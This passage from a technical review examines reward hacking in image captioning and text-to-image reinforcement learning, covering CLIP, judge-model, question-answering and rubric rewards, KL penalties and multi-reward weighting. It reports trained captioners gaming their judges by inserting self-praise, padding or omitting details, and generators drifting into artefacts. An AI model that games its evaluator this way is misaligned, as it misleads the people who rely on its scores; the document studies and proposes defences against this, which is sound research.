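| Ordinary training | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| Rewards for overlap and format | 37.2 | 28.1 |
| Rewards for overlap, format and length | 38.5 | 35.4 |

Without a reward for suitable length, the model began writing short, generic descriptions, which Fang and colleagues call reward hacking. CIDEr was not part of the reward, yet it rose by 6.4 points while the descriptions became less informative. It was a poor check on training with ROUGE because both metrics measure overlap with human text. The action score did reveal the problem, but long descriptions can inflate it. The model scored 38.0 on it before any fine-tuning, when its descriptions were far too long to fit between lines of dialogue and mentioned so many actions that some were bound to match.

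## Do learned judges of captions hold up better?

Unlike overlap scores, CLIP and judge models can take the picture as input along with the caption, so they have the information needed to detect an invented object.

### Similarity to the picture

CLIP converts the picture $I$ and the caption $c$ into two lists of numbers, $f(I)$ and $t(c)$. The reward depends on the angle between them:

$$\text{CLIP-S}=2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(f(I),\,t(c)),\,0\big)$$

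In 2022, *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* used this score to further train an ordinary captioner, with the self-critical method that earlier work had used for CIDEr. The last column of the table gives results from a search test, in which a program uses each generated caption to look for its picture among the test images.

| Reward | CLIP similarity | CIDEr | Right picture found first |
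|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP similarity and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Training on CLIP similarity removed most of the captions' overlap with human-written ones. Some of that loss is harmless, because the new captions mention details that the human ones leave out. But one caption mentions rows of planes outside a terminal window and then ends in "motion position area motionn", and another ends in "motion stance p". CLIP was trained to match text with images, which doesn't require recognising well-formed sentences, so stray words can raise the similarity score wherever they appear.

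The fix was a small network attached to the text half of CLIP. It learned to distinguish human captions from copies in which a program had randomly repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words. Its output, $g(c)$, is the probability that a caption is grammatical, and the new reward was $2\cdot\text{CLIP-S}+g(c)$. This removed most of the garbled endings but also lost about two thirds of the gain in CLIP similarity.

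The search ranked the right picture first for 29.5% of human captions, a lower rate than for either CLIP-trained captioner. This may not mean that the captioners write more distinctive captions than people, because the search engine was also CLIP. Anything that raises CLIP similarity for the wrong reason also helps the search, and the captioner with the garbled endings did best.

Human raters are a better test. They preferred the captioner with the grammar term to the CIDEr-trained one by 51% to 31%, and called the rest ties. They preferred it to the captioner with ordinary training by only 49% to 42%, which could be chance, since the comparison used 50 pictures. CLIP similarity seems to have been a better reward than CIDEr when combined with the grammar term, although the raters did not see captions from the version without that term.

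### Grades from a judge model

Judge models can also fail as rewards, even though a prompt can ask them to consider truth, completeness and grammar together, so they might seem to need no such patch. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried two judges as rewards for a captioner with 3 billion parameters, and the captions developed opposite faults.

One judge was UnifiedReward, a model trained to score images and texts. When it scored the captions, they became shorter until the captioner produced only ":description". Xing and colleagues trace this to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many short captions that name only the main objects. The other was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general vision-language model. It gave higher scores to long answers, so the captioner produced long passages that had little to do with the picture, including repeated claims that the caption was high quality.

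In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) found the same self-praise with a larger judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also received a reference caption. Its prompt listed accuracy, completeness and writing quality as criteria for a single score from 0 to 10. After GRPO training on these scores, captioners with 2 and 3 billion parameters responded to most test images by promising a detailed description and then, instead of giving one, writing praise such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." When GPT-4.1 compared the 3-billion-parameter captioner with its untrained version, it preferred the trained one in 7.8% of cases. The 3-billion-parameter captioner's average score on nine vision-language tests also fell from 77.6 to 47.3.

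The caption is part of the judge model's input, so praise in the caption can influence the grade much as praise from a third party would. But training did not always lead to self-praise. A captioner with 7 billion parameters improved under the same judge and prompt, and the smaller ones did not collapse when the judge had no reference caption. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be luck in sampling, because a policy gradient can reinforce self-praise only after the captioner happens to produce some.

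A stronger judge led to a less obvious failure. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to grade the captions of a 32-billion-parameter model from 0 to 10. The reward rose rapidly throughout, and the captions soon contained fewer false statements. But they also became much shorter and left out more of what was in the picture, especially when the judge had no reference caption. Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements when the judge gives only one overall grade, because it has to search the picture for something the caption lacks instead of checking something the caption says.

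Xing and colleagues' captioner did somewhat better on a test of informativeness after training on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's grades, despite the padding. Their description of judge rewards as "fundamentally unreliable" is too strong for these results.

### Answering questions from the caption

CapRL replaces the grade with a practical test: can a language model that has only the caption answer questions about the picture?

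Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes five multiple-choice questions for each picture. A smaller vision-language model then tries every question several times, with and without the picture. The question stays in the set only if the model does well with the picture and badly without it, which removes questions that anyone could answer from general knowledge. During training, a text-only model receives the caption and answers $N$ questions drawn from the set. The reward is its accuracy:

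$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer to } q_k \text{ from } c \text{ is correct}\big]$$

The options appear in a new random order each time because the text-only model favours certain positions. If the question is about the colour of a frisbee, a caption that mentions a red frisbee earns the point, while a statement that the caption is complete and correct earns nothing.

Xing and colleagues evaluated their captioners with Prism, a framework that also has a text-only model answer questions from captions. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 39.9 to 48.3, level with the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The captioner trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's grades reached 42.5.

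This test has nearly the same form as the reward, and the model answering the questions was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. The test is also rather insensitive to missing detail. The captioner trained on UnifiedReward's grades left out much of the content of charts, yet it scored 38.4 on average and beat the untrained model on 4 of the 11 benchmarks.

A second experiment is more convincing because no judge model graded the captions. Xing and colleagues trained new vision-language models on pictures with captions from different sources, then tested them on benchmarks with known answers. For one set of about a million pictures, replacing the existing captions with CapRL's raised the average score over 12 benchmarks from 57.1 to 59.9. For another set, the average rose from 56.7 to 58.7. The pictures were the same, so CapRL's captions must have been more useful than the ones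 they replaced.

Useful captions can still contain errors, though. A false detail lowers this reward only if it leads to a wrong answer, while any extra detail might raise it by answering a question. *CCCaption* reports a training run that rewarded only correct answers. Late in the run, the reward was still rising, but the share of the captions' statements that were true fell markedly.

Estimates of the harm in finished captioners are small and inconsistent. In *CCCaption*'s tests, the CapRL captioner scored 66.9 for correctness, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) report a slight rise on a different measure of factuality, from 79.3 to 80.5, and a large rise in coverage, from 59.3 to 73.7.

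The reward also allows padding. Huang and colleagues noticed that CapRL's captions often end with a remark that the description should give a text-only model enough information to answer any question. Such a remark can't help the model answer, but it didn't lower the reward either, because the original reward had no penalty for length.

CapRL++, which extends the method to video, does have one. Without it, captions kept growing as training went on, and more than 30% of them hit the length limit and broke off. The added term is

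$$R_{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{up to 2,048 tokens}\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{\text{length}-2048}{1024} & \text{between 2,048 and 3,072}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{beyond 3,072}\end{cases}$$

where a token is a word or part of a word. A caption of 2,560 tokens therefore gets half of this term. On video benchmarks, the captioner trained with the penalty did about as well as the one without it and wrote shorter captions. The allowance is still generous, because 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 words.

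Below that length, adding uncertain detail still increases the reward. Yang and colleagues compared video captions with dense reference descriptions, measuring recall (how much of the reference a caption covers) and precision (how much of the caption the reference supports). For objects in one benchmark, training raised recall from 29.9% to 54.8% and lowered precision from 80.3% to 70.6%. They say some of the unsupported details are real but missing from the references, and others are hallucinations. The captions also got longer, so the number of unsupported details must have grown faster than their share.

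### Criteria written for one picture

To counter self-praise, Huang and colleagues use a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each picture. Five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first describe the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares their captions with one the captioner wrote before training. It treats a detail as true if at least three of the five models mention it, and writes criteria only for details the captioner missed or got wrong. In one example, the caption has to give the inscription on a cake, "24 CARROT CAKE".

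Each criterion $m$ has a weight $w_m$ of 1 for a minor flaw, 2 for an important gap or 3 for a critical error. A text-only judge model decides whether a new caption meets it ($y_m=1$) or not ($y_m=0$), and the reward is

$$G=\frac{\sum_m w_m y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

If a picture has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, a caption that fails only the second scores 4/6, or 0.67. A caption that only praises itself meets none of the criteria and scores 0.

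The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained captioner to its untrained version, on 500 pictures.

| Reward | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE overlap with a reference | 59.6% | 54.0% | 52.2% |
| Grade from 0 to 10, no reference | 66.2% | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Grade from 0 to 10, with reference | 67.2% | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| Criteria for each picture | 70.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |

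The criteria gave the best result at every size and never led to a collapse. They beat the better of the two grading prompts by only 3.6 to 4.6 points. Results for the final design varied from 66.4% to 69.0% in Huang and colleagues' further experiments, so that lead may be partly noise.

Forbidding self-praise worked much less well than scoring captions on specific criteria. In one of those experiments, a judge model that could see the picture scored every caption on four general criteria, one of which ruled out comments on the caption's own quality. The resulting captioner won 55.6% of comparisons, against 67.6% with specific criteria. General criteria mostly reward good prose, and a caption can be fluent, concise and free of boasting but still leave out something in the picture, such as the cake.

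Replacing the small text-only judge with a 72-billion-parameter model that could process the picture made almost no difference (68.4% against 68.6%). Once a criterion specifies the inscription, the judge can check it by reading the caption. The criteria therefore also limit what the reward can detect. They include details that the captioner invented before training, and the reward does not penalise new inventions that contradict none of the criteria.

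### One statement at a time

Several newer rewards try to close that gap by starting from the caption's own statements and checking them against the picture.

*CCCaption* adds such a check to CapRL-style questions. Four vision-language models write about ten questions per picture, which together cover more of the picture than one model's questions would. To compute the correctness reward, the method splits the caption into up to five short statements, has a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model score how well the picture supports each one, from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. The table shows what each part contributed on pictures of charts (ChartQA) and pictures containing text (OCRBench).

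| Reward | ChartQA: questions answered | ChartQA: correctness | OCRBench: questions answered | OCRBench: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Questions only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

With correctness as the only reward, captions of pictures containing text became much less informative. The reward is the average score of a caption's statements, which encourages leaving out low-scoring ones. If five statements score 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the reward is 0.86, and omitting the last one raises it to 0.93, even if that statement is true and important. The question reward counteracts this, and the combination beat the starting model in all four columns, but correctness rose only from 70.2 to 70.6 across nine benchmarks.

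*ClaimDiff-RL* looks for errors where two captions disagree. Gemini 3 Pro Preview compares the generated caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each one against the picture. Either caption may be right, or both, or neither. Omitting a detail counts as an error, and more severe errors have larger weights. Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ and $E_B$ the weighted errors of the generated and reference captions, and $W$ the largest possible weight. The method offers two rewards:

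$$R_{\text{own}}=1-\frac{E_A}{WD}\qquad R_{\text{relative}}=\frac12-\frac{E_A-E_B}{2WD}$$

Suppose there are four differences and the largest weight is 3. If the generated caption has errors worth 4 and the reference has errors worth 2, the first reward is 0.67 and the second, relative reward is 0.42. In training, the relative reward kept captions long and omissions few. The first reward steadily reduced hallucination without a large increase in omissions; training on overall grades had not done this.

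The method's additional rules suggest how a captioner might exploit even this design. A caption with no listed differences gets a neutral reward, since otherwise a very short or vague caption could get full marks. Phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" count as errors when the picture is clear, and captions that use them often get a further penalty. Repetition also counts as an error.

*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes CuRe, a method that checks every claim in a video caption. A large vision-language model sorts the claims into categories, decides which ones the video supports, and matches those with claims from a reference caption. A matched claim earns full credit, a supported claim that is not in the reference earns half, and an unsupported claim earns nothing.

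In one category, let $C$ be the number of claims in the caption, $S$ the number supported, $M$ the number matched and $C^*$ the number in the reference. Then

$$p=\frac{M+\tfrac12(S-M)}{C}\qquad r=\frac{M+\tfrac12 u}{C^*+\tfrac12 u}\qquad u=\min(S-M,\;C^*-M)$$

and the reward is mostly precision, $0.7p+0.3r$, minus a penalty for length.

The limit on $u$ is meant to stop padding. A caption with 10 claims, of which 8 are supported and 5 match a reference with 8 claims, has a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.68. Adding 10 true but trivial claims, such as the colour of each curtain, would raise recall to 0.79 without the limit. With the limit, recall stays at 0.68 and precision falls to 0.58. Gao and colleagues report that without the limit their captioner could raise its recall with correct but redundant details.

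On DREAM-1K, a video captioning benchmark, precision rose from 33.4 for the original model to 48.2 for the finished captioner, while recall fell from 38.3 to 36.3. CapRL++ lowered precision and raised recall, as one would expect from a reward that ignores false details added to a caption. The results are only roughly comparable because the two papers used different reference captions and because Gao and colleagues first trained their captioner on 78,144 captions by Gemini 3.0 Pro, which may explain part of the improvement.

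### What the checkers miss

Checking small claims removes the crudest hacks. None of these rewards gives a caption a higher score for praising itself, and those that count omissions don't favour near-empty captions. The remaining errors are in details that no question covers or that the checker misjudges.

| Reward | What it checks | Does the checker receive the picture? | Cost of a false extra detail |
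|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Answers to prepared questions | No | None, unless it causes a wrong answer |
| Huang and colleagues | Prepared criteria | No | None, unless a criterion covers it |
| *CCCaption* | Answers, and up to five statements from the caption | For the statements only | Some, if it is among the five and the checker rejects it |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Differences from a reference caption | Yes | Some, if the judge lists it and rejects it |
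| Gao and colleagues | Every claim in the caption | Yes (the video) | Some, if the checker rejects it |

Suppose a checker can't count large groups and accepts any plausible number. "Thirty people" and "fifty people" then get the same reward. If the reward also encourages detail, both get more than "a crowd", so training would teach the captioner to give a plausible number whether or not it is correct.

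Errors of this kind are most likely to survive when the checker and the captioner misperceive the same things. In *CCCaption*, the captioner started from the same model that serves as the checker. If that model mistakes a shadow for a bench, the captioner may describe a bench and the checker may confirm it. Huang and colleagues use a vote among five models, which protects against a mistake made by one model but not against a mistake shared by three. Their human annotators noticed that captions written by people still gave more precise counts of objects.

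A judge model used for the final evaluation can miss the same errors as the reward. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the reference captions, judged captions during training and then judged the main test. That test starts from human captions of 160 pictures, so its count of missing facts has a basis independent of Gemini. Its count of hallucinations depends on whether Gemini decides that the picture contradicts a claim. The results therefore show that training reduced the errors Gemini can detect, but not whether it reduced the others. In *CCCaption*, Qwen3-VL-32B helped write the training questions and later compared the finished captions.

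When Huang and colleagues repeated one of their evaluations with four judge models from two companies, their captioner ranked first with all four. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one model's bias, but all four could still miss the same errors.

Recruited annotators also compared captions while looking at the picture. They preferred the 7-billion-parameter captioner to Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 61% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, and to a 32-billion-parameter model in 70%. This is good evidence that people prefer its captions. The annotators did not judge the captioners trained on plain grades, so the evidence that specific criteria are a better reward than a single grade still comes from judge models.

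## Which remedies work, and what does each cost?

FinPercep-RM detects artefacts in restored images, the updated face reward model needs true photographs, and Huang and colleagues' criteria apply to one picture at a time. Other remedies work with almost any reward, and researchers have tested these most directly on text-to-image generators, which make pictures from written prompts.

### DDPO and DRaFT

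Two methods from 2023 showed how thoroughly a score can change an image generator. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step of a diffusion model as an action. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, but the probability of a single step is easy, so the policy gradient becomes

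$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ and $x_0$ is the finished image.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards, using prompts about animals.

| Reward | How a program computes it | What happened to the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small file | Size after JPEG compression | Backgrounds disappeared and the animals became smooth |
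| Large file | The same size, maximised | Noise and sharp edges appeared |
| Attractiveness | A predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings | Natural-looking pictures turned into artistic drawings |
| Match with the prompt | Similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the picture | The match improved greatly, but nearly all the pictures began to look like cartoons or artwork |

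File size was only a convenient test, so the drawings are closer to a real failure. The predictor's highest-rated training images were mostly artwork, so it may score a drawing of a dog higher than a good photograph of one.

The last reward helped the model a lot. Before training, the model never managed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike", and it could improve on such prompts only by learning from easier ones. Black and colleagues suggest that the cartoon style arose either because pictures of animals doing human activities are usually cartoons in the original training data, or because cartoons may be easier for the vision-language model to recognise. They left over-optimisation for future work.

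*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which passes the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. DRaFT raised the same attractiveness score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The images improved at first, but eventually the model produced very similar high-scoring images. Training on the preference model HPSv2 made the images more colourful but less photographic.

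After training with DRaFT on a mixture of three rewards, the model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original did so less than half the time. But the trained model sometimes added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple style.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The most common remedy is the KL penalty. With policy $\pi$ and starting model $\pi_0$, training maximises

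$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}\qquad\text{with}\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

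$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. $\pi^*$ multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The earlier formula for classifier confidence is the case $r(x)=\log p(y\mid x)$.

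Suppose the starting model produces an exploit, a bad image with a high score, once in a million outputs, and the exploit earns one point more than everything else. At a strength of $\beta=0.1$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and it makes up 2% of outputs. Halving the strength to $\beta=0.05$ raises the factor to $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the exploit makes up more than 99% of outputs.

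The penalty can't distinguish exploits from improvements, because both depart from the starting model. Suppose the starting model in the example also produces a better kind of image once in a thousand outputs, and that this image earns half a point more than an ordinary one.

| Penalty strength | Ordinary images | Better images | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 85.4% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
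| 0.072 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 95.5% |

No penalty strength raises the share of better images above a third. If better images have weight $a$ relative to ordinary ones, exploits have weight $a^2$, and the better images' share is $a/(1+a+a^2)$, which peaks at one third when $a=1$. The penalty could do much better with other numbers, for example if the exploit were rarer or earned less.

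Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty completely ineffective. Moving the policy entirely onto a set of outputs with starting probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/p)$, which grows slowly as $p$ shrinks. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Errors above 100 then have a probability of one in a million, and errors above 1,000 one in a billion. Moving the policy to errors above 1,000 instead of errors above 100 raises the penalty from $13.8\beta$ to $20.7\beta$, while the reward grows about tenfold. For any $\beta$, a large enough error therefore adds more reward than penalty. With normally distributed errors, the penalty grows roughly as $t^2$ and eventually exceeds the reward.

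A reward between 0 and 1 limits the damage. With a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$, the best policy can raise one output's odds against another's by a factor of at most about 22,000. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which weakens this protection. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts roughly like 0.01 on the original reward scale.

Diffusion model training usually applies the penalty at every denoising step. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) defines the objective as the final reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the divergences at each step, and uses the penalty to discourage reward hacking and preserve the model's existing abilities. *PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the penalty as the image emerges from the noise. It shows that the best policy at each step still has the exponential form, with expected future reward in place of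 the final reward.

Reports differ on how large the penalty's drawbacks are. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards: correct objects, legible text and PickScore, a model of human preference. Removing the penalty made the pictures considerably worse and less varied. With a suitable penalty, the model reached the same high reward and kept its image quality, but training took longer.

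Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Stable Diffusion 3 in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, and the penalty helped less. In the first three rows below, each column shows a separate training run on that score. The last row shows one model trained on both scores.

| Training | PickScore | Accuracy of text in images |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
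| Flow-GRPO with a penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO on both rewards | 21.60 | 0.91 |

The penalty preserved two thirds of the gain in text accuracy but only an eighth of the gain in PickScore. Mao and colleagues found its strength hard to set, because a large value blocks learning and a small one doesn't stop reward hacking. The longer training in *Flow-GRPO* suggests that their penalised runs may also have needed more time to catch up.

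Clark and colleagues preferred to move the model back after training. They had trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. If $W$ is an original weight matrix and $BA$ is the learned addition, the adjusted model uses

$$W+\alpha BA$$

with $\alpha$ below 1. Lowering $\alpha$ moves the pictures smoothly back toward the original style. In their experiments this worked better than either a KL penalty or early stopping. It needs no retraining, but someone has to look at the pictures and choose $\alpha$, and a smaller value also gives up some of the improvement.

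### Several rewards at once

Adding a second reward helps if it falls when the policy exploits the first. It does nothing about flaws that neither reward registers.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Janus-Pro, an image generator with 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions. They trained it separately on three rewards. HPS predicts human preference, Grounding DINO detects the objects named in the prompt, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

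Each reward mainly improved its own family of scores. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate attractiveness score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and after about 1,200 steps the scores began to collapse. Training on the detector or on ORM steadily raised that reward while the preference, attractiveness and image-quality scores fell. Three other scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward.

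The HPS reward made the pictures bright and oversaturated. The detector and ORM rewards led to plain scenes with the object in the middle, which are easy to check but less varied and less realistic. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, moderate gains on both kinds of score, but the colours were still too strong.

All four runs produced structural artefacts, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing a clean picture with one containing an artefact, and scored them with existing reward models. They counted ties as half correct when calculating accuracy.

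| Reward model | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Picture with artefact scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
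| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The low accuracies have two causes. MANIQA and the attractiveness score more often rated the picture with the artefact higher. Grounding DINO and ORM were usually right when they scored the two pictures in a pair differently, but they tied on about 70% of the pairs. A racket with a bent frame is still recognisably a racket, so the detector gives it a full score. If all the pictures in a GRPO group tie, their advantages are zero and training does nothing to reduce the artefact.

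ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{no}}+p_{\text{yes}}}$$

where $p_{\text{no}}$ and $p_{\text{yes}}$ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. Nobody retrained the model. Instead, a program repeatedly collected its mistakes, had a language model rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final question names irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The 80% may be slightly flattering, because Hong and colleagues tuned the question on about 200 pictures of the same kind.

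They then added ArtifactReward to each earlier set-up and to T2I-R1, which already combined four rewards. The table shows realism scores on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the pictures.

| Reward | 1 billion parameters | With ArtifactReward | 7 billion parameters | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
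| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Preference training gave the smaller model oversaturated colours and artefacts, but it also raised the model's realism from 0.355 to 0.452. Every other reward raised realism too. On this measure, none of those runs meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which requires a result worse than the starting model. The larger model started with much higher realism, and HPS lowered it from 0.547 to 0.475 and made the pictures less consistent with the prompts. As in image restoration, a flawed reward seems more likely to help when the starting model is weak.

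Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten cases. It was also a better addition to HPS than the detector was. In the smaller model, HPS reached 0.576 with ArtifactReward and 0.481 with the detector. However, ArtifactReward requires an extra pass through a vision-language model for each picture, and it lowered the attractiveness grade in three of the smaller model's five runs. Part of that fall may be desirable if excessive colour had raised the earlier grades. GPT-4o did all the grading, so people might see smaller gains.

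### Choosing the weights

Using a weighted sum also means choosing the weights. When Mao and colleagues trained one model on both PickScore and text accuracy, the only measured improvement was in text accuracy.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *TIR-Agent*, where a vision-language model chooses which image-restoration tool to apply next. When they simply combined several image-quality metrics into one reward, the agent exploited some at the expense of others.

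Their solution gives more weight to any metric that is falling behind. For metric $k$, let $r_k$ be the current average reward and $\bar r_k$ its running average over earlier batches. The method computes

$$\hat w_k=1-\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r_k-\bar r_k}{\bar r_k},-\epsilon,\epsilon\right)$$

and a softmax turns these values into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two metrics, one 5% below its running average and the other 5% above. If the limit $\epsilon$ allows changes of that size, the values are 1.05 and 0.95, and the weights are 52.5% and 47.5%.

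That correction is mild. The method also computes a separate GRPO advantage for each metric before adding them up, which may matter more. This prevents a metric that ranges from 0 to 100 from outweighing one that ranges from 0 to 1.

TIR-Agent beat nine other restoration systems in 15 of 18 comparisons, which covered six metrics on three groups of damaged images. Both full-reference and no-reference metrics improved, so it did not improve one kind by worsening the other. However, the reward uses the same kinds of metric, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. If all the metrics rise because of a shared weakness, the weights will barely change. Training also required eight large graphics processors for the agent and another 32 smaller ones to run the tools, though most of that computation is due to the tool use rather than the weighting.

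### Limits for each prompt and each step

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the highest score a good picture can get depends on the prompt. A good picture of a plain stone wall may never score as high on attractiveness as one of a sunset. If training pushes for the same score on both, the model can reach it for the wall only through some shortcut.

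One paper blames a loss of the form $C-\sum_k w_kR_k$, where $C$ is a target shared by all prompts. But $C$ can't be the cause, because a constant doesn't affect the gradient. The paper's method differs by giving each prompt its own target, at which the loss can stop pushing the rewards higher.

Before training, the starting model makes 50 pictures for each prompt. The method scores them on every reward and keeps the Pareto frontier, the pictures that no other picture beats on one reward without scoring lower on another. Training then moves the scores of new pictures toward the frontier. Optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points with the smallest total distance between them, determines which frontier points each picture should approach.

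The method also drops rewards that seem unsafe. GPT-4o periodically inspects the generated pictures for early signs of collapse, and when it finds them, training drops the weak reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In Ba and colleagues' main experiment, only ICT and HP remained of the four reward models. Each agreed with people's choices 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. The method then updates the frontier during training, so the target can rise.

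Afterwards, 48% of pictures scored higher than the starting model's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36% after training on HP alone and at most 30% after training on weighted sums of all four rewards. Only 17% scored higher on all four, though this was the highest percentage of any method. An average score may not show how few pictures improve on every reward.

Ten annotators comparing pictures for 300 prompts preferred the Pareto-guided model to the starting model in 76% of comparisons, to a model trained on a weighted sum of rewards in 80%, and to one trained on HP alone in 61%. The model trained only on HP, an accurate reward, came closest to the Pareto-guided model, which suggests that the choice of reward matters at least as much as the number of rewards. Building the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer. Ba and colleagues trained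 with DRaFT's gradients, so these results may not hold for GRPO.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, vary the reward between denoising steps instead of between prompts. DDPO gives every step the same final reward. In the early steps, the image is mostly noise and the reward is little guide to whether a step was good. By the last steps, the composition is fixed and further optimisation mainly exaggerates details. Their method therefore applies the preference reward only in the middle steps. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise, and late steps for staying close to the picture the starting model would have made.

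Yan and colleagues trained with each method until the attractiveness score was close to 6, then compared the other scores. This is fairer than giving each method the same number of steps, which would make a method that learns slowly seem safe. DPOK is a policy gradient method like DDPO, but with a KL penalty.

| Training | Attractiveness (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | Variety of pictures |
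|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.643 |
| Stage-guided | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.653 |

DDPO lowered both preference scores and made the pictures less varied. DPOK's KL penalty preserved variety, but its pictures had a much lower ImageReward score. The stage-guided method raised all three other scores, though it still showed minor losses late in training, once the attractiveness score passed about 7. Yan and colleagues consider some over-optimisation inevitable.

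### Rewards that change with the policy

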